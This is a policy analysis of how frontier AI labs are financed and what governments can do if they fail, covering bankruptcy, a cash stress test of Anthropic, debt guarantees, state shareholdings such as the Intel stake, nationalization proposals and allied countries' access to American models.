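A lab that filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 of American law could usually keep operating while the court held off its creditors. It could also abandon contracts it couldn't afford, including some of its compute commitments, and the suppliers would then claim their losses along with the other creditors. The lab would still need cash for electricity and salaries.

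| Asset | What happens to it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power connections | A new owner takes them over | Decades |
| Chips | Lenders or leasing companies sell them or rent them out | Perhaps five years, at a falling value |
| Model weights | The court can approve a sale | Until much better models appear |
| Code and research notes | They go to the buyer of the company | Years, if someone understands them |
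| The team's unwritten knowledge | Employees take it to other jobs | It fades as the team scatters |
| Reservations for future compute | Suppliers offer the capacity to others | Of no further use to the lab |

A government is in a stronger position if it has its own licensed copy of the weights. American bankruptcy law lets a software licensee that keeps paying continue to use the software even if the bankrupt company abandons the contract. An agency that reaches the model over the internet has only a service contract, and the service ends when the servers stop. A failing lab may also lose the security staff who protect its weights from theft.

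The collapse of the telecoms industry after 2000 is an encouraging precedent in some ways. Companies had borrowed heavily to lay far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and prices crashed. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and WorldCom followed in July, but their networks kept carrying traffic. New owners bought fibre for a small fraction of its cost, and internet companies later used much of it.

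Chips age much faster than fibre, which can last for decades and whose owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. If new chips offer 40% more computing per dollar each year, a cluster tied up in a legal dispute for two years will then have to compete with machines that offer about twice as much. Some chips are also harder to rent out again. A credit analyst points out in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom helps produce, suit fewer users than Nvidia's.

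In late 2026 compute was so scarce that a creditor who took over a failed lab's chips could probably have rented them out quickly. But if the lab had failed because customers no longer wanted AI, other labs would have been giving up capacity too, and the chips would have been worth much less.

Global Crossing also shows why a state might care who buys a failed company. A Hong Kong company, Hutchison Whampoa, and a company controlled by Singapore's government agreed to buy most of the reorganised business for $250 million. American security officials objected to Hutchison, which withdrew in 2003. The Singaporean company bought the stake alone, after accepting security conditions. The United States protected its interests without paying for the network, but the process took nearly two years, which would be a very long time in AI.

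### A stress test of Anthropic

Anthropic's published figures allow a rough estimate of how long a leading lab could last if investors and lenders refused it any more money. The table is an illustration, not a forecast, and it relies on these assumptions:

- **Cash:** $249 billion at the start, the post-listing total calculated earlier.
- **Compute:** $70 billion in the first year, as the company disclosed. After that it pays $103 billion a year, the average that Tom's Hardware estimates for the five largest deals once suppliers have delivered everything.
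- **Other costs:** $23 billion a year, roughly the third-quarter rate without a $2 billion charge for donations that used no cash.
- **Revenue:** either it stays at the third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, or it halves at once and stays there.

| Cash left after | Revenue stalls at $68 billion | Revenue halves to $34 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $224 billion | $190 billion |
| Year 2 | $166 billion | $98 billion |
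| Year 3 | $108 billion | $6 billion |
| Year 4 | $50 billion | none |
| Year 5 | none | none |

Anthropic would last nearly five years if its revenue stalled and about three if it halved. Without the money it raised in its November listing, it would have lasted a little under three years in the first case and under two in the second.

How long Anthropic could last without new investment depends as much on its contracts as on its cash. The $103 billion probably includes the SpaceX agreements, which could cost $37 billion a year. Anthropic can cancel these fairly easily, and if it did so after the first year, its cash would last more than eleven years with stalled revenue and about four and a half with halved revenue. It couldn't cancel much more. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters found in an earlier draft of the prospectus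 that Anthropic had to pay about 80% of its planned compute spending whether or not it used the capacity.

The test leaves out borrowing, but Anthropic has credit lines and an agreement that lets it pay some of its rent by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom. If Anthropic misses revenue targets, the interest rate on the notes rises from 9% to 13%, which would add about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount, and Broadcom could swap the notes for shares at 85% of the market price. Anthropic would still have access to this money in a slump, but using it would be expensive for the other shareholders.

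A lab that expected to run out of cash in three years would start conserving it now, probably within the first year, by renting out spare chips and training fewer models. A state could therefore lose much of the lab's future work while the lab still had over $100 billion in the bank.

### Official warnings and the case for calm

The Bank for International Settlements' January 2026 bulletin found that, relative to the American economy, the increase in AI investment was about as large as the increase during the shale oil boom of the 2010s, and half as large as during the technology boom of the late 1990s. Spending has risen a lot since, so that comparison is now too reassuring. The bulletin also found that private lenders were charging AI companies about the same as other borrowers, while shareholders were expecting extraordinary profits. Either the lenders were underestimating the risk or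 the shareholders were expecting too much. By the autumn, lenders had decided that CoreWeave, at least, was much riskier than they had thought.

The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2026 that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter lending, would reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points. By October it had become more worried, as described earlier.

Both institutions were writing about the economy and the financial system, not a state's supply of models. A lab funded entirely by shareholders could close without hurting any bank, but the government would still lose a supplier. Conversely, a data centre company could default on $20 billion of debt while its chips kept running for the same customers.

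Fast revenue growth and profits from other businesses are good reasons to worry less about the leading companies. In the stress test, Anthropic would need about $126 billion of annual revenue to cover its costs from the second year, a little under twice its third-quarter pace. Its revenue grew 47% in that quarter, and at that rate it would reach the required level in less than six months. Customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also have large profits from other businesses.

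But OpenAI had been growing quickly too, until its revenue stopped growing for two months after its latest model was poorly received. The two labs are also cutting prices to compete. The investor Dan Niles calculates that their combined revenue growth slowed from 75% in the second quarter to 48% in the third, while their combined losses rose from $7.9 billion to about $8.4 billion, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026). Growth of 48% in three months is still remarkable, and the losses are small beside Anthropic's cash. Smaller cloud companies are the most likely to fail. Gartner, a research firm, expects more than 80% of them to lose their independence, though someone else would presumably take over their data centres.

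### OpenAI and the federal backstop

The question of a government rescue came up a year before the market fell. On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help pay for its chips. She said a federal "backstop" would make loans cheaper and let OpenAI borrow a larger share of the cost.

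The reaction was hostile, and within hours Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments. She said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" that government and industry both had a part in building up American technology. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies, and that if one failed, others would take its place.

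Sam Altman also responded that day, saying that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. He thought governments might build and own AI infrastructure themselves, as long as they also received the profits. He added that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees, but only for American chip factories.

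Reporters then drew attention to a letter OpenAI had sent to the White House on 27 October, nine days before Friar's remark. In it, OpenAI asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and electrical equipment. It also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. The company didn't ask for guarantees on its own debts, so the letter doesn't directly contradict Altman's statement. But a 35% credit on $10 billion of equipment is worth $3.5 billion to whoever builds the data centre, and unlike a guarantee, it costs the taxpayer money even if the project succeeds.

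### Should a government guarantee the debt?

Supporters of guarantees can point out that investors ignore the wider benefits of AI, such as a better-defended power grid, and may abandon a project worth keeping for the country as a whole. A panic can also close a sound company that can't renew its loans that month. Walter Bagehot, a Victorian editor of The Economist, advised central banks to lend freely in a panic to sound borrowers, at a high interest rate and against good security. This rule is hard to apply to a frontier lab because its chips make poor security and nobody can be sure whether the lab is sound until the revenue arrives.

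The United States has rescued an important supplier this way before. In 1971 Congress guaranteed $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed, which made military aircraft and was in financial trouble because of a civilian airliner. The bill passed the Senate by one vote. Lockheed repaid the banks by 1977, and the government made a profit on its fees. But $250 million then is about $2 billion in today's money, while CoreWeave alone owed $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026.

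The main objection to a rescue is that companies take more risk if they expect one. Suppose a lab wants to borrow $20 billion for a data centre that will earn $30 billion if demand is strong and $6 billion if it is weak, with equal chances. The data centre would earn $18 billion on average, less than it costs. Lenders who want $21 billion back on average would need $36 billion if demand is strong, which is more than the data centre would earn. They would refuse to lend unless the government guaranteed the loan.

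| With a guarantee (illustration) | Strong demand | Weak demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre earns | $30 billion | $6 billion | $18 billion |
| Lenders receive | $21 billion | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Lab keeps | $9 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| Taxpayers pay | nothing | $15 billion | $7.5 billion |

The lab now wants to build, and the lenders have no reason to stop it. The project would make sense for the country only if the public gained at least $3 billion from it in ways the lab couldn't charge for. A government could rarely measure these gains, and the lab would have an incentive to exaggerate them.

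A partial guarantee reduces the problem. In the $63 billion deal described earlier, Broadcom guarantees only 72.5% of what Anthropic still owes. If $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. The lenders therefore have a reason to check whether Anthropic can pay. A government could offer the same kind of guarantee and charge a fee for it.

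Companies may expect a rescue even if the law doesn't promise one. Sacks's statement should have discouraged them, but a year later Trump intervened at Nvidia and said he didn't want to preside over a financial collapse. A lender could reasonably conclude that the government would rescue a large enough company. A guarantee would also give the government a financial interest in a lab's sales, so it might hesitate to take a dangerous but profitable model off the market.

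Sacks's argument that other labs would fill the gap is convincing if one company fails because of its own mistakes, but weaker if investors abandon the whole industry, since every lab would then be cutting back at once. Even then, a government can save a capability without saving the people who invested in it. Iridium, a satellite telephone company, went bankrupt in 1999 after spending about $5 billion, and its owners planned to let the satellites burn up in the atmosphere. In December 2000 the Pentagon signed a two-year contract worth $72 million, and new investors bought the whole system for $25 million, so soldiers could keep using the phones even though the original investors lost nearly everything.

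Iridium's satellites were already in orbit, so the Pentagon only had to help pay to run them. A government could keep an existing AI model available fairly cheaply in the same way, but to get the next model it would also have to pay for research and training. Anthropic's compute for research and training, including its own use of Claude, cost at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $12 billion a year before salaries. That is a little over 1% of the American defence budget, though the cost has been rising quickly.

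## Should the state own a share or build its own frontier AI?

A government that doesn't want its supply of AI to depend on private investors could invest in a lab itself or fund its own project. This helps only if the money pays for AI development. A lab receives no cash when the government buys existing shares on the stock exchange or accepts shares as a gift. Several popular proposals would therefore give the public part of the profits without making it any more certain that the next model will be built.

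| Proposal | New money for the lab? | State's say over decisions | Who gains from the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small passive stake | Only if the state pays cash for new shares | Little | Mostly private investors |
| Donated shares in a public fund | No | Little or none | Mostly private investors |
| Levy of half the shares, with votes | No | Large | The public and investors equally |
| Publicly owned compute | No, but it has another source of capacity | Over who uses the machines | Depends on the rent |
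| Joint project with companies and allies | Yes | Shared with the partners | Whoever the agreement names |
| Many partial controls ("soft nationalization") | No | Large on some questions | Private investors |
| Full nationalization | Yes, and the state must keep paying | Complete, at least legally | The state |

### Britain's oil company

In 1914 the British government bought just over half of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company to secure fuel for the Royal Navy. The navy was replacing coal with oil, which Britain hardly produced, and Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of it, didn't want to rely on Royal Dutch Shell and the American oil companies. Anglo-Persian had found oil in Persia, now Iran, but was short of money. The government invested £2.2 million, about 4% of that year's naval budget.

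The company used this money to expand. The navy signed a long-term contract for fuel oil, and the government appointed two directors with a veto. The Treasury promised to use the veto only on questions such as foreign and naval policy and to leave ordinary business alone. Britain had kept a struggling supplier going and could stop a foreign competitor from buying it.

But it had not bought control of the oil fields. Persia received 16% of the company's profits, so cheap fuel for the navy reduced Persia's income, and this became one of its grievances. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951. Three years later, after a coup that Britain and the United States supported, the company returned with only 40% of a new consortium.

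Ownership didn't guarantee deliveries to Britain either. During the 1973 oil crisis, when the state still owned nearly half of the company, by then called BP, Prime Minister Edward Heath asked it to put British customers first. BP's chairman, Eric Drake, refused because the company had obligations to customers elsewhere, and said the government would have to pass a law to force him.

A majority stake in a frontier lab would have similar gaps, because the lab needs chips made mostly in Taiwan and researchers who can resign. It would also cost far more than Britain's stake, which Britain bought while the company was small and needed the money. Just over half of Anthropic would have cost about $830 billion at its market value on 3 December 2026, nearly a year of American defence spending.

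### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the Commerce Department would receive up to 433.3 million shares for $8.87 billion. Intel was already due to receive $5.7 billion of this as CHIPS Act grants, and the other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. So the government added almost nothing to what it had already promised, although Intel would get some of it sooner and with fewer conditions. The government also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the resulting profits, as Roytburg reports in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026).

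The US government's Intel shares carry votes, but the Commerce Department must cast them as Intel's directors recommend. The main exceptions are votes that could harm Intel's relationship with the government or break the agreement. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the shares would be non-voting, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The government has no board seat and no right to inside information. The arrangement mostly strengthens the directors. If every shareholder votes, opponents of the board now need about 55% of the votes the government doesn't hold, instead of 50%.

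The government has more influence through its warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price. If Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At $95, the price at which Intel sold new shares in August 2026, that right would be worth about $18 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. This gives Intel a strong reason to keep the foundry business. A government could use similar warrants to discourage a lab from selling its model weights abroad, without any say in the lab's daily business.

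The stake has been very profitable on paper. At $95 a share, the government's full holding was worth $41 billion. Government backing may also have helped Intel raise money. In *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, Lincicome (2026) cites a calculation that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less if its shares had merely kept pace with the chip industry. He attributes part of the difference to the chief executive's turnaround plan and much of the rest to politics.

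Lincicome, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, considers this harmful because companies without government backing look riskier and have to pay more for capital. This is a serious objection to backing only one company if the state wants several suppliers of frontier AI.

Even with the state as its largest shareholder, Intel still needed to raise money on the stock market. It sold about 242 million new shares in August 2026, according to Intel's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). At the offer price, those shares were worth $23 billion, more than two and a half times what the government had agreed to pay a year earlier.

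### Forty-one companies

The US government now holds stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. They include a magnet maker, mining companies and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. In July, Roytburg found about $26.7 billion invested in 30 deals across four agencies, but no official list of the deals. Only one of those agencies, the Development Finance Corporation, had clear legal authority to own shares, and Congress had created that authority for projects abroad. Under budget rules, a share purchase counts as spending, but there is little provision for recording a gain, so the profit on the government's Intel stake appears in no budget document.

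A state can also control particular decisions without buying ordinary shares. When Japan's Nippon Steel took over U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government obtained a golden share, which lets it veto certain decisions. It used the share that year to stop U.S. Steel from ending production at an Illinois plant that Lincicome calls antiquated. A golden share in an AI lab could let a government block a foreign takeover. It could also let a politician protect local jobs at the lab's expense, and it wouldn't oblige anyone to fund the next model.

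### Public funds for AI shares

Sam Altman first suggested in 2025 that OpenAI give the government some of its shares. Later discussions settled on 5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), which described the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI hoped other labs would contribute too. In November investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that valuation, 5% would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American.

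SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI would donate the shares, so it would receive no cash. The company still had to raise money from investors that month and had already cut its target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion. A public stake would not have reduced that shortfall unless investors took it as a sign that the government would protect the company.

The best argument for a small stake is political. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that people may trust AI companies more if the public shares in the gains, and that giving up a few percent of its shares could cost a company less than harsh regulation or a break-up. But this also makes the offer suspicious, because a company could give up shares in exchange for lenient treatment. One investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the offer looked like a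 "political move" to win favour with the administration.

Officials also disagreed about what to do with the shares. Semafor reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked what the public would receive, since he doesn't expect AI companies to pay normal dividends "for a very long time".

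Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger share and would make it compulsory. His bill would give the public half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales, through a one-time tax paid in shares (Roll Call, 2026). The public would also get voting rights and as many board seats as the other shareholders (Fortune, 2026). A seven-member commission would use the votes to block harmful decisions (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

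This proposal would give the public real power, unlike the other proposals for public shareholding. The commission would represent outsiders whom a model might harm, while an ordinary shareholder has little reason to care about them. At Anthropic, the commission would have less power than the bill's supporters might expect unless Congress also overrode the arrangement that gives the founders' special share 50.1% of the ordinary votes.

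The main difficulty is the levy's effect on future investors. An investor considering putting $10 billion into a lab might expect the shares to double. If she is sure the levy won't be repeated, she still expects to end up with $20 billion. If she sees an even chance of another 50% levy, she expects only $15 billion, so her expected profit falls by half. Sanders answers that the tax would happen only once, but a government that has taken half a company will struggle to convince investors that it won't do so again.

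Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year by distributing 5% of its value. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell $350 billion of shares every year, nearly four times the size of Anthropic's record listing. The fund would then compete with the labs for the same investors' money.

The bill would also make companies such as Google separate their AI business from their other businesses. Google's AI researchers would then lose the advertising profits that pay for much of their work and would need outside investors. Both provisions would make frontier AI more dependent on the capital market, although Sanders might accept this because he also wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

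Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it wouldn't lose any invested money. But if the companies lost value, the fund would too, and the payments people had come to expect would shrink. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The incoming Democratic Congress would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

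Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that Trump would prefer companies to offer the government stakes voluntarily, though he said he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics. Few companies are volunteering. Semafor reports that executives at Microsoft and Meta responded coldly to the idea in June.

### A stake in Nvidia

After helping to restore Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Trump said he had thought about asking for a stake in the company and that it was "probably not too late", according to Townhall. White House officials said people should take the idea seriously, but Trump had not yet raised it with Nvidia.

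Bessent rejected the idea of a government stake in Nvidia in August 2025. "I don't think Nvidia needs financial support," he said, as quoted by the Taipei Times (2025). His objection is stronger now, given Nvidia's profits. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* adds that the government can't copy the Intel deal because it never awarded Nvidia comparable grants to convert into shares.

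Nvidia was worth about $4 trillion on the day of Huang's return, so a tenth of it would have cost roughly $400 billion, about 45 times the price of the Intel stake. A purchase that large could easily push the price up. For the same money, the government could pay for more than five years of compute at Anthropic's current level of commitments.

Taxpayers already get something back for the government's help to Nvidia, which answers one possible argument for buying its shares. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* explains that, under a January 2026 rule, the government takes a share of the proceeds from certain chips it lets companies sell to China. Trump worried instead that a purchase could expose the government to claims of insider trading. Officials know about export decisions before investors do. If they bought Nvidia shares on Monday and approved a large sale to China on Tuesday, whoever sold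 them the shares would have good reason to complain.

### When the regulator owns shares

Suppose the government owns 5% of OpenAI and asks the company to test a new model for three more months. If investors respond by cutting OpenAI's value by $50 billion, the public's shares lose $2.5 billion. The officials who asked for the delay then have to justify that loss as well as their decision.

The government already gains when companies do well because it taxes their profits, but this doesn't create the same conflict, since taxes apply to every company. If Anthropic loses business to OpenAI, the government eventually collects less tax from Anthropic and more from OpenAI. A government that owned shares only in OpenAI would gain from the switch, even if its stake added little to what it already collects in tax. Federal tax takes up to $21 of every $100 of profit, and a 5% stake would add a claim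 on about $4 of the remaining $79.

| Effect of a government decision (illustration) | Owns 5% of OpenAI only | Owns 5% of both labs |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion of value moves from Anthropic to OpenAI | Gains $5 billion | No change |
| A safety rule costs each lab $50 billion of value | Loses $2.5 billion | Loses $5 billion |

If the state held equal stakes in all the labs, it would have no financial reason to favour one, but a rule that applied to two of them would cost it twice as much as if it had a stake in only one. A $5 billion loss would still be less than 0.1% of annual federal spending, so the Treasury could ignore it. A politician who had boasted about the investment would find the loss harder to ignore. Trump, for example, took credit in June 2026 for the rise in Intel's share price.

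Sanders's fund would create a much larger conflict of interest. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, an annual payment of $1,000 would fall by about $100. Voters who want AI to slow down might then change their minds. Supporters can reply that the same voters would suffer from an accident, so unlike private investors, they have reason to weigh the risk against the payment. This argument is good if voters understand the risk, but they would notice a smaller payment much more easily.

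Kalash suggests that a separate fund hold the state's shares, with few or no votes, and that the ministries that regulate or buy AI have no part in managing the fund. The companies would get no exemption from competition law, liability or safety rules, and no promise of a bailout. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* points to the danger of a bailout in particular, because a government that owns shares in a company has one more reason to spend public money on rescuing it.

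These rules would keep the fund out of the company's business, but officials elsewhere in government could still help a company whose success makes them look good. Lincicome writes that Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, to use Intel's factories when Cook came to the White House in August 2025 to ask for a tariff exemption. If that was Cook's public visit on 6 August, it came more than two weeks before the Intel deal, so the stake can't fully explain the pressure. But Nvidia and SpaceX also made deals with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure.

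Nvidia has a particular reason to keep the Commerce Department happy, because the department holds the Intel shares and also decides how many chips Nvidia may sell to China. By May 2026 it had approved sales of 879,868 chips by Nvidia and its competitor AMD to Chinese-linked companies, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). These figures are no evidence that the department traded licences for orders, but Nvidia might do Intel a favour without being asked.

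If the aim is only to share the profits, a tax is simpler than owning shares and doesn't give the government a reason to favour one lab over others. But a tax raises little while a lab makes losses, whereas shares can gain value long before the lab makes a profit.

### Public compute and joint projects

A state that wants protection from a loss of funding could own computers instead of shares. It could build a data centre, rent most of the capacity to labs in normal times and take it back if they failed. Suppose it buys $20 billion of chips that last five years and rents them out for $5 billion a year. Over those five years it would receive $25 billion to cover the chips, electricity and staff. If a slump halved the rent from the start, it would receive $12.5 billion and taxpayers would bear the loss. But the state would still have the machines when private companies were cutting back.

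At these rents, a state would need about $48 billion of chips every five years to match the compute Anthropic uses for research and training, which costs roughly $12 billion a year.

The main weakness of the idea is that chips alone don't produce a frontier model. Kalash proposes that when governments support a lab with compute, they ask for something in return, such as a guarantee of continued service and an escrow arrangement, in which a third party keeps a copy of essential material and releases it if the lab fails. That would keep the latest model running, but the government would still have to hire enough of the lab's researchers to train the next one.

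A joint project would bring in the researchers from the start. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies train frontier models together in highly secure facilities. They would first agree on a pilot project, invest more if it went well, and then bring the remaining private projects into the partnership. Later they would seek agreements with rival states. Members would get access to the most advanced chips, which would give countries a reason to join.

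Belfield argues that such a project would have more legitimacy than one run by a single company or country, and that the partners could protect it better against theft and misuse. He also expected that frontier training would soon be too expensive for anyone except the richest companies and states, requiring hundreds of billions of dollars in total by 2030, which no start-up could raise. Anthropic has since raised more than $250 billion, so the cost argument is weaker than it was in 2024, but the arguments about legitimacy and security don't depend on it.

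A joint project would change the source of the money, but several parliaments would have to keep funding it. International projects also tend to be slow. The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, signed their agreement in 2006 and expected it to start operating in 2016. Its managers now plan to begin research in 2034. Belfield's pilot would let governments find out early whether they could work faster. But once the partnership had absorbed the private labs, governments would have no competitor to turn to if it fell behind or made a serious mistake.

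### Soft nationalization

Some analysts expect the state to gain control of AI labs through many partial measures, which they call soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a possible sequence. The government first requires labs to report on their models and have them tested, then requires them to get permission for some training runs and releases. Later, security agencies get priority access to computing capacity, and some development becomes classified. The government would formally take over labs only if these measures failed, or after a crisis.

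This approach lets a government concentrate on the decisions that affect security without having to buy shares or manage thousands of researchers. The Cairo Review compares the likely result to the defence industry, where private companies work under close government control.

The comparison with the Pentagon leaves out who pays for development. The Pentagon funds much of the development it controls, while a frontier lab under similar restrictions would still have to satisfy investors, who would want better terms if officials often delayed its models. The government could compensate by guaranteeing orders or paying for the extra testing, but then control would no longer be cheap.

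The measures so far have also been improvised. The Cairo Review points to the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, in which nobody seemed to know who had the authority to decide on a release. It warns that such interventions make open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive because the US government can't withdraw them at short notice. A formal review with deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce this problem.

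Kalash counts subsidies, government purchases and export controls as forms of nationalization and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. This definition is rather too broad. By that standard, most of the drug industry would be partly nationalized, since regulators decide which medicines it may sell. People who hear "nationalization" may assume that the state has taken responsibility for funding the labs, which it hasn't.

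### Taking over a lab

Full nationalization is easiest to justify in an emergency, when a lab has built something so dangerous that no private owner should decide what happens to it. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning and says the United States is far from a formal takeover.

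The president probably couldn't take over an AI company alone. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress could pass a law authorizing a takeover, but the researchers could still resign, and taking over Google's AI work would require separating it from the rest of the company.

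The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. At its market value on 3 December, Anthropic would cost $1.63 trillion. If the government borrowed that at 4.5%, the interest would be about $73 billion a year, slightly more than the company's compute commitments for the next twelve months. The purchase price would go to the former shareholders, so the government would have to pay for the compute as well.

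## How do countries without a leading lab secure access?

The United States can debate whether to buy, regulate or replace its labs. Countries without a leading lab depend on foreign companies, which need investors to keep operating, and on the foreign government that can tell those companies whom to serve. A Portuguese hospital that pays for both Claude and ChatGPT has some protection if Anthropic runs out of money, but none if Washington restricts American models in general. Portuguese voters don't elect the officials who would make that decision.

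Nearly every country lacks a leading lab. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. The fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from those two countries.

### What the June restrictions did abroad

Customers in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning on 12 June 2026. Companies using the models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the government order applied to Anthropic regardless of platform. Most had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies plan for a supplier's failure but had not planned for a supplier's government forbidding it to deliver.

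Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with tighter safeguards. According to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and coordinate with the US government on how it releases current and future models. Foreign customers' access to the next model therefore depends partly on procedures their own governments did not help negotiate.

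The practical damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and few laboratories can have built much around it. IO+ nonetheless describes severe disruption to European science, and the French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned that an American "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics.

Governments worried more about the precedent. President Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. A spokesperson for the European Commission said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

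Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou. The comparison explains why even close allies don't fully trust assurances. But it makes independence look easier than it is, because a frontier model needs a better successor within months, whereas a navigation satellite can do the same job for ten years.

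They conclude that most states should give up on training frontier models and buy cheaper kinds of protection:

- **Computers under national control** that run open-weight or licensed models for the government and essential services, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.
- **Models adapted to national languages**, for a few million dollars each.
- **Staff who can test and operate AI systems**, for tens of millions a year.

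They also want governments to negotiate guarantees, such as published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. This is sensible, though a guarantee may not outlast the administration that gives it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access to American AI technology, and the Trump administration rescinded it four months later.

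Governments have tried three main strategies so far.

| Strategy | Access in a crisis | Influence over development | Financial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states buy shares in American labs | No better than other customers', unless a separate agreement provides it | Little formally, some while a lab needs their next investment | Very large so far |
| Britain and the EU fund domestic firms and compute | To weaker models, once the compute exists | Some over domestic firms, little over American labs | Possible but unproven |
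| States run open-weight models | To any version they have already stored | None over the next version, but they can adapt this one | None directly |

### Gulf money in American labs

Abu Dhabi's main AI investor is MGX, which the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded in 2024. According to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, joined the $65 billion round that followed and bought more shares when the company went public. It also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round and invested in SpaceX and its AI division. Qatar's sovereign fund also joined Anthropic's $65 billion round.

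MGX told Bloomberg that its Anthropic stake showed a paper gain of about $20 billion at the close of the first day's trading. The stake must have been worth more than the gain, so MGX owned at least 1.5% of the company.

The shares give investors much less power than you would expect from the sums invested. If MGX's shares have ordinary votes, 1.5% of the company gives it less than 1% of the votes, because the founders' special share outweighs everyone else's. In a July 2025 memo that Wired published, Dario Amodei told staff that he wanted purely financial investment from the Gulf, but admitted that the prospect of future rounds could still give these investors some soft power.

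American law also encourages Gulf funds to ask for few rights when they invest. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American company. Since a 2018 law, it can also review smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology or data if the investor gets a board seat, non-public technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. A fund that does without these rights can usually invest without a long review, but it gets no inside knowledge of the next model and no say in who may use it.

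In 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had made a fund owned by Saudi Aramco sell its stake in Rain AI, an AI chip start-up that Sam Altman had also backed. The Trump administration has since promised faster reviews to investors from friendly countries that keep their distance from China.

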